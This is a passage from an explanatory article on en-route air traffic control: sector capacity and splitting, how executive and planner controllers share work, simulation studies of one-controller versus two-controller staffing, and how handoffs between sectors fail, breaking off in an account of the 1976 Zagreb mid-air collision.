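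Extra sectors also protect against surges. Maastricht's sectors held about nine aircraft on average, although their declared limits were nearly twice that. Flights arrive unevenly because departures are delayed and climb rates vary. In most sectors, the number of aircraft present followed a Poisson distribution, the pattern produced by independent random arrivals. Wangnick concluded that a centre must hold average traffic to about half the limit to keep surges within it. In one Brussels sector, the number of aircraft exceeded the limit for sustained work in 1.3 percent of minutes and the limit for short peaks in 0.3 percent.

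Suppose a group holds 36 aircraft on average in three equal sectors, each with a limit of 18. Each sector averages 12 aircraft and, with Poisson arrivals, exceeds its limit 3.7 percent of the time. Adding a fourth sector lowers the average to nine, but each sector is now a quarter smaller, so by the square-root relation its limit falls to about 15.6. Each sector exceeds that limit 2.2 percent of the time, compared with 0.2 percent if the limit had stayed at 18. The fourth sector therefore cuts the time spent over the limit by less than half.

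Staffing that team takes more than two people. Wangnick found that Maastricht needed 3.3 controllers on shift for each open sector, because people take breaks and traffic changes faster than rosters can. He describes the cost of capacity as growing exponentially. His curve is based on rounded averages, and other steep curves might fit equally well, but the worked example with the 2007 values has the same shape, with each doubling of the number of teams adding about five aircraft. With the 2015 values, each doubling adds more than the last, which is hard to reconcile with what happened at Maastricht.

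From 2017 to 2019, the average traffic per sector over the whole centre rose from 8.3 to 9.3 aircraft. Among groups with the same number of sectors open, it rose by less than one aircraft, and in groups with four open it fell slightly. The centre-wide average rose more because a little more capacity per sector let supervisors work with two or three sectors in a group at times when they would previously have opened four or more.

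### Where splitting stops

Short transit times are one limit on how far a sector can usefully be split. According to SKYbrary, a sector that aircraft cross in under about five minutes is inefficient with present equipment. The example sector can therefore be split across the flow only once, because a quarter of it takes 4.3 minutes to cross. In Welch's fit, conflicts limit the capacity of the smallest sectors, whereas the usual explanation is that handoffs set the minimum size. The outcome for controllers is similar either way, because a team in a tiny sector has little time to notice and solve a conflict before the aircraft leave.

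They also need room to turn aircraft. The lengthwise strips in the example are 19.5 miles wide. If controllers keep aircraft two and a half miles inside each boundary to avoid coordination, 14.5 miles remain. Two aircraft fit easily side by side, but a wide turn to let one fall behind the other may cross into the neighbouring strip, and the controllers then have to call the other team.

Controllers also need enough distance along the route to put aircraft in line. The MITRE paper simulated 54 combinations of traffic flow and required spacing, and found that the extra delay from lack of space disappeared at about 100 nautical miles. In simulations of arrivals at six airports, controllers with less than 50 miles mostly had to put aircraft in holding patterns, while those with 100 miles could usually just slow them down. The 100-mile standard applies to a whole centre or approach unit, so several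 sectors can share the job, but they then have to agree on the order of the aircraft and on who slows which one.

Frequencies, working positions and qualified controllers also limit splitting. Sectors within radio range of each other cannot share a frequency, and aircraft at cruising height can receive signals from more than 200 miles away. Sedov and colleagues expected simple, straight boundaries to make it easier for controllers to qualify on both the whole sector and its parts. At night Maastricht keeps at least one team on each of its three sector groups, even when traffic would allow fewer, because controllers' licences do not extend across groups. According to Payne, the FAA staffs a shift for the sectors that normal peak traffic requires, with a reserve for breaks and training. To open one more sector than that, a supervisor has to take people from the reserve.

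## How the executive and planner controllers divide the work

The capacity equations treat a sector's team as one worker with a single time budget. Most busy sectors actually have two controllers, who must decide from minute to minute how to divide the work. Hunger and Materne write in *The Impact of Single Controller Operation vs. Dual-Operator Setups on Workload* that working in pairs allows European centres to accept more flights per sector than one controller could safely handle.

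### One climb from start to finish

SKYbrary's *Executive and Planner Controller* follows an invented flight, IVB995, through a sector. The flight is level at FL 320 and its crew want FL 400. The planner controller starts work on receiving the estimate, a message that forecasts the flight's entry into the sector. The flight is then still several minutes away, and its crew are not yet in contact with this sector.

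The planner first chooses an exit level for IVB995, which will climb in the sector. ABC123 is cruising at FL 400 and will leave the sector at the same point, so the planner sets IVB995's exit level at FL 380. The planner then checks the climb for conflicts and finds that DJK0905 will cross the route at FL 360. The planner therefore advises the executive controller to clear IVB995 only to FL 340 at first, 2,000 feet below the crossing flight.

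To judge whether two flights conflict, controllers work out how close the flights will come to each other. According to SKYbrary's *The Area Controller*, controllers compare that distance with the separation minimum plus a small buffer for uncertainty. If the distance is too short and vertical separation is not yet assured, they need a plan, which the planner normally makes.

If IVB995 had been due to meet another flight just inside the boundary, the planner would have phoned the previous sector to ask for a different level or heading. *Trustworthy AI* (2025), a field study in Britain, found that controllers consider it bad controlling to hand over an aircraft in any state other than the one the sectors agreed.

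When the crew of IVB995 call in, the executive confirms that they want FL 400 and clears them to FL 340. A few minutes later the executive sees that the flight is climbing fast enough to pass safely above DJK0905 and suggests to the planner that it could go straight to FL 380. The planner agrees, the crew confirm that they can keep up the rate, and the executive clears them to FL 380. At the executive's request, the planner then calls the next sector for approval of a direct route, so that the flight can reach FL 400 sooner. Once IVB995 is above DJK0905, the executive sends it on the direct route, then has it climb to FL 400 once it is also clear of ABC123.

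The planner had to decide on FL 340 before anyone could see how fast the flight would climb, so they had to allow for a slow climb. The executive had the radar picture and could make a better decision. According to SKYbrary, the executive should follow the planner's plan but also question and change it, as happened here. Early plans like this will sometimes make a flight level off needlessly to prevent a conflict that would never have happened. But they also spare the executive work whose timing nobody can choose. With the 2007 values, each conflict takes 50 seconds of the team's time.

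### How far ahead each controller looks

Neither SKYbrary nor the FAA gives a time horizon in minutes for either role in its list of duties, but one can be inferred from the work. The planner starts before a flight enters the sector and plans through to its exit. In the 156-mile example sector, which aircraft cross in 17 minutes, a planner who receives the estimate five minutes before entry plans up to 22 minutes ahead. The executive mostly looks ahead as far as the next instruction or two, which for IVB995 meant the few minutes until it crossed DJK0905's track. Hunger and colleagues describe software that predicts conflicts between 2 and 20 minutes ahead, which covers most of both jobs, but they do not divide that range between the two controllers.

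How much further ahead the planner works than the executive depends on the sector. Mackay's *Is Paper Safer?* (1999) compared eight control rooms in France and the Netherlands. Aircraft stayed in the Paris centre's sectors for an average of 25 minutes or more, but in Maastricht's for only two to five. At Maastricht, 80 percent of a controller's conversations were to greet aircraft or pass them on, and controllers had little need for long-term planning and could react to what they saw on the radar. Splitting a sector across the traffic flow therefore adds handoffs and leaves the planner less of each flight to plan.

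### Which tasks either controller may take

In the FAA's lists, giving control instructions belongs to both controllers, as separation does. For most other tasks, one controller leads and the other helps:

| Task | Executive controller | Planner controller |
|---|---|---|
| Separation | Responsible | Responsible |
| Control instructions | Initiates | Initiates |
| Radio | Monitors and operates | Monitors when nothing more important is waiting |
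| Automated handoffs | Accepts and starts | Helps to keep the sector running smoothly, and tells the executive at once |
| Other handoffs | Helps when needed | Accepts and starts, and makes sure the executive knows |
| Calls to other sectors | Helps when needed | Leads |
| Computer entries | Enters own instructions | Enters own, and the executive's when aware of them |

The two controllers share responsibility for the sector, but they are not both answerable for every mistake. In the 2014 edition of its order on running facilities, the FAA said it did not intend the team concept to hold the team accountable for one member's action when an error occurred. Both controllers therefore have a duty to act on a conflict that either of them sees, but the one who gives a wrong instruction can still be blamed for it.

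According to the Transportation Research Board, an American centre may add a third controller in very heavy traffic, although managers do not normally plan for one. This coordinator, also called a tracker, makes calls, advises the other two and can take on almost any of their work.

European practice varies. According to SKYbrary, the two controllers have equal authority unless local procedures say otherwise, whereas in an airline crew the captain has the final say. *Human communication, mutual awareness and system dependability* (Rognin and Blanquart, 2001) describes the centre at Shannon, Ireland, where official documents called the planner the executive's assistant. In practice, both controllers were accountable for all the traffic in the sector, and either could talk to the pilots or take over the other's work. Controllers can swap work because they train in both roles. Software can make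 this harder, because in some systems only one of the two can use certain windows or change certain parts of an aircraft's label.

### How the pair keep track of each other

The two controllers can share tasks this freely only if each knows what the other is doing. Rognin and Blanquart call this mutual awareness. They say it requires both controllers to understand the situation and each to know that the other understands it.

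Much of how the executive and planner work together depends on where they sit. At Shannon they worked side by side, and each could see the other's screens and notes. The planner heard the executive's instructions to pilots directly, and could tell from the executive's posture and gaze which aircraft they were attending to. When one of them pointed at the radar screen, the other knew which flight to watch. The planner read a flight's direction and expected times from printed data, while the executive worked them out from its movement on the radar, so they might notice an error in one source because it didn't match the other.

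The printed data came on flight strips, slips of paper that each showed one flight's plan, and controllers write every change of level or route on them. Mackay spent four months with a team at the Paris centre and made detailed notes on more than 100 hours of work, nearly half of it on video. She found that planners used the position of a strip to show how urgent it was. A planner kept a new strip to one side, out of the executive's sight, if it did not matter yet. The planner moved it to the edge of the executive's view if it would need attention soon, and put it on top of the executive's own strips if it was urgent. Leaning into the executive's space meant the problem could not wait. The executive could still finish another task first, knowing the strip was there. Controllers at Bordeaux laid the strips out on a stepped table, and the planner slid each one towards the executive as the aircraft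 moved through the airspace.

Controllers also used telephone calls to inform the colleague beside them. Paris planners phrased what they said for that colleague as well as for the controller on the line, and controllers at Shannon sometimes repeated aloud what the other person had told them.

Working controllers on the Paris team rarely had to ask for help, because colleagues often stepped in first. In light and moderate traffic, team members who had no position to work stood near those who did, following the traffic while they chatted. A visiting American pilot mistook this for idleness. A controller would break off an interview with Mackay in mid-sentence to pick up a phone or deal with a problem at a nearby position, then come back up to half an hour later and finish the sentence.

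Controllers talk less when traffic becomes complex. Mackay saw them also cut their writing to a minimum, although they kept touching the strips, while an earlier French study she cites found that they wrote more. Rognin and Blanquart report that controllers immediately return to explicit communication when something goes wrong. This is consistent with their talking less in complex traffic if they do not treat heavy traffic itself as a problem. At the peak, a pair would then rely mostly on what they see and overhear, and communicate explicitly only after a problem appears.

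*Interpersonal trust, institutional trust and trust in technology in Air Traffic Control* (2026) reports that British controllers use more unspoken coordination with experienced colleagues whose style they know. With a newly qualified or unfamiliar controller, they make their intentions explicit and work more formally.

The Paris and Shannon studies date from the era of paper strips, which digital strips have since replaced in Europe's lower-airspace centres (Huber, Gramlich and Grundgeiger, 2020, *From Paper Flight Strips to Digital Strip Systems*). A screen can show everything that was printed on a strip, but replacing what controllers did with the strips is harder. Durso, Batsakes and colleagues (2004), in *The Use of Flight Progress Strips While Working Live Traffic*, counted how American controllers used theirs and found that some uses changed with staffing and with the way the team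 cooperated, which suggests that some of the handling was for a colleague's benefit. At Maastricht, Mackay found that controllers ignored an early set of electronic strips because the computer arranged them automatically, and wrote notes on pads of old paper strips instead. When a planner moves a strip by hand, the executive can see what the planner is concerned about, but the executive can't see this from a list that the computer sorts.

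Ollagnon and colleagues (2011) found the same problem in later equipment, which tended to separate controllers, and proposed a large touch table that several people could use at once. Mackay worried that the prototypes she had seen divided tasks more sharply between the controllers. This made it clearer who was responsible but left less overlap in which one could catch the other's mistakes.

### What goes wrong inside the pair

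A controller who relies on a gesture or an overheard call gets no confirmation that the other has noticed it. Rognin and Blanquart warn that two controllers can stop sharing the same picture while both still think they share it. They describe this as a risk, not as something they observed, but it could have happened to IVB995. Suppose the planner marks FL 340 on the label while the executive is busy with another crew. The executive misses the mark and clears the flight to FL 380, expecting the planner to speak up if there is a conflict. The planner hears the clearance and assumes that the executive has seen DJK0905 and is satisfied with the climb rate. Either controller could prevent the conflict, but each relies on the other to do it.

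A second controller can improve safety much less when they rely on the first. If each controller, working carefully, would miss one conflict in 100, two controllers checking independently would both miss only one in 10,000. But if the second trusts the first and checks only half of the cases, both would miss about one in 200, so the second controller would halve the risk instead of cutting it by a factor of 100.

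The written rules do little to prevent this. According to SKYbrary, each controller normally tries to monitor the other as much as possible (the four-eye principle), but this monitoring cannot formally be one of their duties. The FAA makes both controllers responsible for separation but does not specify who checks which aircraft, or when.

Overhearing is also least reliable when the planner is doing their main job, because a planner on the telephone may miss what the executive tells a crew or what a crew reports. According to SKYbrary, the executive is therefore responsible for telling the planner about anything significant, such as an emergency, that the planner may have missed during a call.

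Planners can also start doing the executive's work. Willems, Heiney and Sollenberger (2005), in *Study of an ATC Baseline for the Evaluation of Team Configurations*, ran an experiment for the FAA with 30 controllers, some of whom worked as planners with added duties covering several sectors. Controllers in that role tended to go back to dealing with immediate traffic, particularly when the load was high. They also had to read a radar display, a computer readout and paper strips, and they picked up less information because they spent more time moving their eyes between them. The added duties made the role harder than a normal planner's, so the experiment does not show how often this happens on an ordinary sector.

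At one arrival every 75 seconds, as in the 2007 example, a planner who spends five minutes helping with separation lets four aircraft arrive without anyone having checked their entry or exit. Some of them will bring conflicts that a phone call could have removed. A few minutes later, the executive, who was already busy enough to need help, has to resolve those conflicts too.

When one controller is struggling, the two can swap jobs completely. In Paris, Mackay watched a senior controller take over from a junior one who could not manage five aircraft. He then reprimanded her for doing nothing after the swap, not for failing to cope. Even a beginner was expected to pick up the phone, if only to hand it to someone else.

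A planner can also cause trouble by taking a correct action without telling the executive. Silently accepting a handoff commits the executive to traffic that the executive may not have allowed for. If the planner silently starts a handoff to the next sector, the executive may turn or climb the aircraft without getting that sector's approval, which is now required. The FAA therefore requires the planner to tell the executive immediately about any automated handoff. The executive can cause similar trouble by turning an aircraft while the planner is promising the next sector that it will arrive on its planned route.

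### Moving handoffs and separation to the planner

The executive can be fully loaded while the planner still has time to spare, which is a reason to move some tasks to the planner. Leiden and Kopardekar (2004) tested this in *An evaluation of task load distribution between en route sector team positions*. They broke each controller's job into detailed tasks and simulated these as events to predict the load on each position. They compared the roles of the time with an arrangement in which the planner took on some of the handoffs and some responsibility for separation, and found that the load could be spread more evenly across the team.

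Balancing the load between the two controllers shortens the longest waits. Suppose the executive is busy 80 percent of the time and the planner 40 percent, and tasks that take up 20 percent of the executive's time move to the planner. Both are now busy 60 percent of the time. In the simple queueing model used earlier, the average wait for the executive's attention falls from four times the length of a task to one and a half times. The planner's own tasks wait longer, but the worst delays in the sector are gone.

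The controllers lose some of this gain because they have to tell each other about the tasks that move. If each of those tasks is a 15-second handoff and the planner's report on it takes three seconds of both controllers' time, both are busy 64 percent of the time and the average wait is about 1.8 task lengths. That is still less than half the original wait, so the reports add much less waiting than the transfer removes.

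Separation is harder to move from the executive to the planner than handoffs are. A handoff has a clear beginning and end, and the planner can report it in a few words. To keep two aircraft apart, a controller has to watch them until they have passed, and any instruction to either crew has to fit with the executive's other instructions on the frequency. A simulation that adds up task times can show that the planner has time for this work, but not whether the two controllers would keep track of who was watching which pair of aircraft, or whether the planner would still look after the next arrivals. The human controllers in the FAA experiment, working under load, tended to neglect the longer-range work.

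## What a second controller adds, and what happens without one

To measure how much a planner helps, researchers have to give controllers the same traffic with and without one. Two FAA simulations did this, but both also tested new software, so staffing was not the only thing that changed.

### Alone and in pairs on two New York sectors

For *Optimization of Air Traffic Control Information Presentation (OAIP) in the En Route Environment* (2021), Zingale, Woroch and colleagues had 16 controllers from nine American centres work simulated traffic in two sectors of the New York centre. Sector 10 is a high sector that mostly handles departures from Philadelphia, New York and Washington. Sector 27 lies partly beneath it and handles arrivals into Philadelphia. Eight of the controllers were very experienced, nearly all with at least 15 years in centres, and the other eight had five years or fewer.

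Each controller worked both sectors as the executive controller, alone and with a planner of similar experience, in 40-minute runs. Moderate traffic was close to the Monitor Alert value, which is 15 aircraft for Sector 10 and 12 for Sector 27, and busy traffic was about 30 percent above it. Half of the aircraft could exchange text messages with controllers. In busy runs, each sector held on average only one more aircraft at a time than in moderate runs, but pilots made 40 percent more calls in Sector 10 and 28 percent more in Sector 27.

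Every two minutes the controllers pressed a key from 1 (extremely low workload) to 10 (extremely high). One group of four pressed 1 almost every time, so Zingale and colleagues left it out, and these averages come from the other 12:

| Workload rating | Sector 10 | Sector 27 |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 3.83 | 4.06 |
| With a planner | 2.83 | 3.03 |
| Moderate traffic | 2.65 | 2.57 |
| Busy traffic | 4.01 | 4.52 |

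A planner lowered the executive's workload rating by about one point. Busy traffic raised it by 1.4 points in one sector and 1.9 in the other, so the planner offset between half and three quarters of the increase. The ratings did not differ significantly between experienced and new controllers. In the questionnaires, the experienced controllers found Sector 10 harder to work alone than the new ones did, so experience did not make up for the lack of a second controller.

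The effects on the traffic itself were smaller. In Sector 27, executives with a planner accepted incoming aircraft an average of 116 seconds before the boundary, compared with 105 seconds when alone. They forgot to send 11.7 aircraft per run to the next frequency, compared with 13.5 when alone. In about 24 cases per run, an aircraft came within five miles of the sector's edge before anyone had started a handoff, and having a planner did not significantly change that number.

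Zingale and colleagues excluded losses of separation that the controllers could not have prevented, such as conflicts with aircraft in unstaffed neighbouring sectors. The remaining four all happened to controllers working alone, three of them in busy traffic. In one, the Sector 27 controller sent an electronic request to hand an aircraft over at FL 250. The Sector 10 controller did not answer, and the aircraft came into conflict with another in his sector. He was recorded expressing surprise that he was responsible for it. A planner normally answers such requests.

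This evidence is weaker than it looks because all four losses came from one group in its first four test runs. Each test day had four runs with the same staffing, so that group worked its whole first day without a planner. Inexperience with the airspace and the software could explain the losses just as well as the missing planner.

### How many aircraft a planner is worth

The earlier FAA simulation measured how many more aircraft two controllers could handle than one. Willems and Hah (2008), in *Future En Route Workstation Study (FEWS II)*, recruited 12 controllers with an average of 17.5 years' experience and paired them. In some runs the pair shared a high sector as executive and planner. In the others, one worked the high sector alone while the other worked the adjacent low sector. Traffic in the high sector rose from five aircraft to as many as 50 in 50 minutes, and the controllers stopped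 when they felt they could no longer work it safely.

Willems and Hah also varied the equipment. Controllers used three different workstations, and either spoke to every aircraft by radio or could send text messages to about 70 percent of them. A straight line fitted to each condition gives the number of aircraft at which the executive's workload reached 6 out of 10. Averaged over the three workstations, the numbers are:

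| Aircraft at a workload of 6 | Radio only | With text messages |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 25.0 | 25.6 |
| With a planner | 26.2 | 31.1 |

The planner added little more than one aircraft, or 5 percent, with radio only, but more than five, or 21 percent, with text messages. A planner can do little to shorten the executive's radio work, but can type a clearance while the executive is talking to someone else. In the New York simulation, planners made 42 percent of their teams' entries in the text message system.

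Text messages on their own barely helped a lone controller, who also had to do the typing. Entering an instruction took longer when it was sent as a message, averaging 2.5 seconds instead of 2.0 across six common kinds of entry.

The two simulations agree better than their different designs would suggest. At equal traffic, the fitted lines from the 2008 simulation were about a third of a point higher for a lone controller than for one with a planner when all communication was by radio, and about 1.3 points higher when 70 percent of aircraft took messages. The difference in the New York simulation was one point, with half of the aircraft equipped. Some of this agreement may be luck, since the sectors, software and controllers all differed.

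The 2008 figures have no margins of error. In the first 14 minutes, before any pair had stopped, staffing and text messages together had a significant effect on workload, but staffing alone did not. The pairs also differed a great deal. One committed 14 breaches of procedure, such as letting an aircraft leave without the next frequency, and another 53. The first pair to give up, with at most 23 aircraft, was working as executive and planner with text messages, which was the best combination on average.

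Controllers also rated their mental demand after each run. Executives' ratings were no different whether or not they had a planner, but Willems and Hah warned against reading much into this, because runs ended when the controllers were overloaded, with or without a planner. Planners rated their own mental demand about as high as executives did.

### From traffic to a number of positions

The FAA has more than 750 centre sectors over the continental United States and cannot run an experiment for each, so it uses the task-load model that MITRE built for sector capacity. *Study Charge and Background*, the first chapter of the Transportation Research Board's 2010 review, explains how the model came to be used for staffing. In the 1990s the FAA had estimated staff from the number of flights, and its estimates were much higher than centre managers thought reasonable. A committee of the board pointed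 out in 1997 that a flight count does not reflect the tasks each flight requires, and recommended timing those tasks.

Analysts reconstruct the traffic in a sector from records of past flights and flight plans, then add up the time needed for the tasks this traffic creates, much as the capacity models do. They convert this total, the task load, into the number of controllers the sector needed, which the FAA calls positions to traffic.

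Since 2007 the FAA has used the results in its yearly workforce plan. Two other models forecast traffic and add allowances for breaks, training and holidays. The FAA then averages the result with each centre's past productivity, that of similar centres and the advice of local managers. It plans for a range of 10 percent either side of that average, so a centre with an average of 250 controllers would have a range of 225 to 275.

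The model's weak step is the conversion of workload into a need for a second controller. According to the Transportation Research Board, the model includes only the executive controller's tasks. It leaves out the planner's calls and plans, and the time the two spend keeping each other informed. The model therefore calculates only how busy the executive is, and the need for a planner has to be inferred from that.

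The model is meant to show whether a sector needs a planner, but the executive's load also depends on whether there is one, because an executive working alone does the planner's work too. In the New York simulation, executives used the new software 40 percent less in Sector 10 and 33 percent less in Sector 27 when a planner sat beside them. A planner's value also depends on equipment. In two sectors with the same executive task load, a planner could allow one more aircraft in the first, where everyone uses the radio, and five more in the second, with different equipment.

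In 2010, the Transportation Research Board recommended that the FAA collect more data from experiments and working sectors to test the model's main assumptions. That need remained in 2014, when the Board's *The Federal Aviation Administration's Approach for Determining Future Air Traffic Controller Staffing* found that the FAA's models were good enough for first estimates at towers and approach units, but that those for centres could be improved.

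### One controller by design

The German Aerospace Center has instead tried to do without the planner. In its concept of single-controller operation, one person routinely works a sector, handling nearly as much traffic as a pair would. Hunger and colleagues contrast this with lone working today, which is seldom planned. In Lithuania, approach and tower controllers may work alone by plan, but they then look after only safety, not efficiency. The German concept is for airspace above FL 245, where no aircraft fly under visual rules. Such flights can add heavily to a controller's workload.

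One person can take over the planner's work only if software does part of it. The German team built six tools. Set against the planner's duties, they cover the following:

| Planner's duty | What replaces it |
|---|---|
| Agreeing levels with other sectors | Software accepts requests that cause no conflict |
| Preparing each aircraft's exit | A timeline lists aircraft by exit time, with their exit levels |
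| Finding conflicts early and planning around them | Software marks the conflict and proposes a clear route |
| Noticing what the executive has missed | Coloured circles and frames mark aircraft that need attention |
| Questioning the executive's decisions | Nothing |

The other two tools are a shaded map laid over the radar picture and a set of sounds that carry information. Every aircraft in the simulation also had text messaging, with replies about as fast as by voice.

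The concept drops the item in the last row of the table. Hunger and colleagues acknowledge that a lone controller has nobody else to spot a critical situation, and that people who rely on automation can lose track of the traffic. They cite the 2002 mid-air collision at Überlingen, where the controller was alone and overloaded, and argue that controllers working under their concept would have support that he lacked.

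In autumn 2023, 12 controllers tested the system in a simulator, alone and in pairs, at two traffic levels, each about 80 percent of the sector's declared limit or somewhat higher. Hunger and colleagues compared losses of separation, aircraft that left the sector at the wrong flight level, radio use, distance flown and fuel burnt. They found no harm to safety or efficiency when controllers worked alone.

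The workload results are less clear. Hunger and Materne report that controllers' workload ratings did not differ significantly between the two arrangements, but that lone controllers took significantly longer to give a rating when prompted for one. Slow responses are a common sign that a person has little attention to spare.

Hunger and Materne also treat the change from two controllers to one as an increase in traffic per controller. Scaled to a 10 percent increase, the extra workload is 2 or 3 percent. Traffic per controller doubles when one does the work of two, so if they scaled linearly, lone controllers rated their workload 20 to 30 percent higher than pairs did. In the FAA's New York ratings, lone controllers' workload was about 35 percent higher, a difference that can easily fall short of statistical significance with 12 people.

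They also found that 10 percent more traffic raised workload by 14 percent in pairs but only 10 percent for lone controllers, and took this as a point in favour of working alone. But the same increase in workload is a smaller percentage of a higher starting level. If lone controllers began 25 percent higher, their 10 percent rise equals 12.5 percent of the pairs' starting rating, close to the pairs' own 14 percent.

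The safety result has a similar limit. The New York simulation produced four losses of separation in 128 recorded runs. At that rate, 12 controllers who each work four conditions would have one or two losses in total, which is too few to show whether controllers have more when they work alone.

Hunger and colleagues claim that single-controller operation is feasible in normal conditions. They do not claim to show how a lone controller would cope with an emergency or a failure of the tools, and they recommend testing that next, along with other traffic levels and neighbouring sectors that each have one controller. In that last case, a call between sectors about a problem the software could not settle would interrupt both controllers, and nobody could take over their radios. Hunger and colleagues estimate that single-controller operation could raise cost efficiency by 40 percent, but they calculated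 this figure rather than measuring it in the trial.

The American controllers' use of software gives some reason to doubt that it can replace a second controller. A lone controller in Sector 27 used the rerouting tool 4.2 times per run in moderate traffic but only 1.4 times in busy traffic. The controllers said that they went back to "talking and turning" when traffic built up and that the menus were cumbersome. Only half of them ever used the conflict-prediction software on the executive's display. The German tools that act automatically, such as by accepting requests, avoid this problem, but controllers still need time to read the proposals that other tools make.

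### A second person or a second sector

A supervisor with one spare controller can seat them beside the first, or split the sector and give each controller half. No experiment here compared the two, because Willems and Hah gave the separated controllers two different sectors, not two halves of one. Their figures can be combined with the earlier result that a cut across the flow raises capacity by about 32 percent with the 2007 values:

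| Two controllers | Radio only | With text messages |
|---|---|---|
| Together on the whole sector | 26 | 31 |
| Each alone on half of it | 33 | 34 |

The bottom row favors splitting because the 32 percent comes from an equation for whole teams and leaves out the calls that a new boundary causes, which lone controllers would have to make themselves. Even so, with radio only, splitting adds about eight aircraft and the planner adds about one. With text messages, the difference between the two arrangements shrinks to three aircraft, and the extra calls could cancel that advantage.

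When the radio frequency limits a sector, splitting the sector is a better choice than adding a planner, because a second sector brings a second frequency and a planner cannot relieve the first. In the busy New York runs, pilots' calls alone took up 21 to 22 percent of the time, even though half of the aircraft could use messages instead of voice. If the controllers spoke for about as long, the frequency was in use for more than 40 percent of the time.

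Adding a planner helps more than splitting the sector when the sector is already short. Aircraft spent about seven and a half minutes in the two New York sectors in moderate traffic. A cut across the flow would leave less than four minutes in each half, below the five that SKYbrary gives as a practical minimum. A planner also helps more when the work is mostly coordination, which a new boundary would increase, or when conflicts are hard to see. In two of the four losses of separation in New York, the controller had drawn a ring around one of the aircraft, apparently to watch its distance from the other, and then gave the instruction that brought them too close together. A planner who was listening might have objected in time, but a controller on another frequency would not have heard the instruction.

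## Handoffs between sectors and how they fail

Radio contact, permission to enter and responsibility for separation do not all pass to the next sector at the same time. For a few minutes two teams each do part of the job, and the handoff fails when one team is wrong about what the other has done.

### From offer to boundary

A jet at 480 knots covers eight miles a minute. Suppose its controller offers it to the next sector 24 miles before the boundary, the receiving team accepts, and the pilots change frequency with ten miles to go. Under the FAA's *Transfer of Radar Identification* and related rules, the two controllers' powers then change like this:

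| Miles to the boundary | Who talks to the pilots | Who is responsible for the jet | Who can change its path |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 24 | Sending controller | Sending controller | Sending controller |
| 24 to 10 | Sending controller | Sending controller | Sending controller, with the receiving controller's spoken approval |
| 10 to 0 | Receiving controller | Sending controller | Receiving controller, with the sending controller's agreement |
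| Past the boundary | Receiving controller | Receiving controller | Receiving controller |

The sending controller can offer a handoff by keyboard, by telephone or by pointing at the aircraft on the other controller's screen. By telephone, the controller gives, in this order, the aircraft's position relative to something both controllers can see, its call sign, its assigned altitude, and anything the label does not show, such as a heading. The position comes first so that the receiving controller can find the right aircraft before hearing the rest. The reply "radar contact" means that the receiving controller has identified the aircraft and that it may enter the sector. If a code in the label indicates that the computer's track is unreliable, the controllers have to speak to each other, even if the offer was made by keyboard.

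For the last ten miles, which take 75 seconds, the controller responsible for the jet can no longer talk to its pilots. The FAA therefore requires the sending controller to act before the pilots switch frequencies. That controller must resolve conflicts, speak to the controller of any third sector the jet will cross on the way, and tell the receiving controller about any restriction issued to keep the jet apart from other aircraft.

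### Aircraft that only clip a sector

An aircraft detouring around a storm may cross just the corner of a neighbouring sector. Handing it off and back would take four radio exchanges, two on each frequency. At nine seconds each, that is 36 seconds of radio time for a jet that spends perhaps 75 seconds in the corner.

Controllers use a point-out instead, which passes on the aircraft's identity but not its radio contact. After the same label check as in a handoff, the neighbouring controller replies "point out approved", and the aircraft crosses that sector while its pilots stay on the original frequency. The original controller is still responsible for handing it off to the sector after that.

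In a point-out, the neighbouring controller has to keep other traffic in the sector away from the incoming aircraft but cannot talk to its pilots. The neighbour must therefore either set conditions before approving, such as a level to hold, or move the other traffic. For the same reason, the original controller must ask again before changing the aircraft's path, height or speed after the approval. If the neighbour does not respond to an electronic point-out, the original controller has to phone, because silence does not count as approval.

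### Agreements that replace the call

Silence counts as approval where the two sides have agreed to this in advance. Facilities, such as two centres or a centre and an approach unit, do so in a letter of agreement. The letter might set the level at which all arrivals for a certain airport cross the boundary, so that controllers don't have to phone about each one.

Many American flights depend on these letters. *User-Efficient Airspace Boundary Specification for Air Traffic Control Facilities*, a MITRE paper, gives a median of six facilities per flight for the main airlines, not counting towers. It also explains that the letters are so rigid because controllers on both sides need something simple to fall back on if they lose contact with each other. Temporary restrictions, such as 20 miles between successive aircraft, take five to 30 minutes to negotiate and usually stay in place for hours.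 Controllers in the same building can settle an unusual crossing far faster by looking at each other's displays or turning round to ask.

Inside a centre, managers can publish procedures that let aircraft enter a neighbouring sector's airspace without individual approval. When controllers use entries in an aircraft's radar label instead of a call, the FAA treats a controller who accepts the handoff as having received the information in the label's last line. A controller who does not understand the entry has to say so.

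Each of these arrangements saves a call on every normal flight but makes exceptions easier to miss. Controllers take the absence of a call to mean that everything is as agreed, so when one forgets to report an exception, the other assumes there is none.

The FAA's *Air Traffic Control* (2014), an earlier edition of the handbook, similarly had centres send on a revised arrival estimate when it changed by three minutes or more. A jet at 480 knots could therefore be almost 24 nautical miles from its expected position without anyone breaking a rule.

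### How transfers fail

Some aircraft enter the next sector without the receiving controller's agreement, usually because the sending controller has forgotten the handoff or has not noticed that nobody accepted it. An aircraft at 480 knots covers five miles in 37 seconds, so a controller who notices the mistake five miles from the boundary has little time to phone the next sector and may have to turn the aircraft away. The receiving team has had no chance to set conditions and may already have traffic at the same level.

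An agreed change can also go unrecorded, for instance when a controller puts an aircraft on a heading but leaves the heading out of the label. This is harder to catch than a missing handoff because the receiving team sees a normal offer with plausible data and has no reason to question it.

Pilots may end up on the wrong frequency because they misheard it, the controller gave the wrong one, or the controller forgot to tell them to change. No controller can then instruct the aircraft. The sending controller thinks the pilots have switched to the next sector's frequency, and the receiving controller, who cannot know exactly when to expect them, may take several minutes to notice that they haven't called.

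At a boundary, two controllers may each act on the same conflict. Suppose two jets at FL 350 are converging from opposite sides, each still in its own sector. If both controllers descend their own jet by 1,000 feet without speaking to each other, the jets are still at the same level and both controllers think they have solved the problem. To prevent this, one American controller calls the other, says "traffic", identifies the aircraft and states a restriction, for example that the other jet must stay at FL 350. The reply "traffic observed" means that the listener has identified the aircraft, will comply and is now responsible for keeping the two apart.

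The reverse case, in which neither controller acts, is more dangerous. It happens when each thinks the conflict is the other's responsibility, or when each has only half the information needed to see it. Both of the following accidents ended this way, after smaller failures of the other kinds.

### Zagreb, 1976

On 10 September 1976, a British Airways Trident and a Yugoslav Inex-Adria DC-9 collided at 33,000 feet near Zagreb, killing all 176 people on both aircraft. Zagreb's controllers worked three sectors stacked by height, with boundaries at 25,000 and 31,000 feet. According to Aviation Safety Network's *Accident McDonnell Douglas DC-9-32 YU-AJR, Friday 10 September 1976*, the Trident's crew first called the upper sector at 10:04 GMT, and its controller, Gradimir Tasić, asked them to report passing the Zagreb radio beacon at FL 330.

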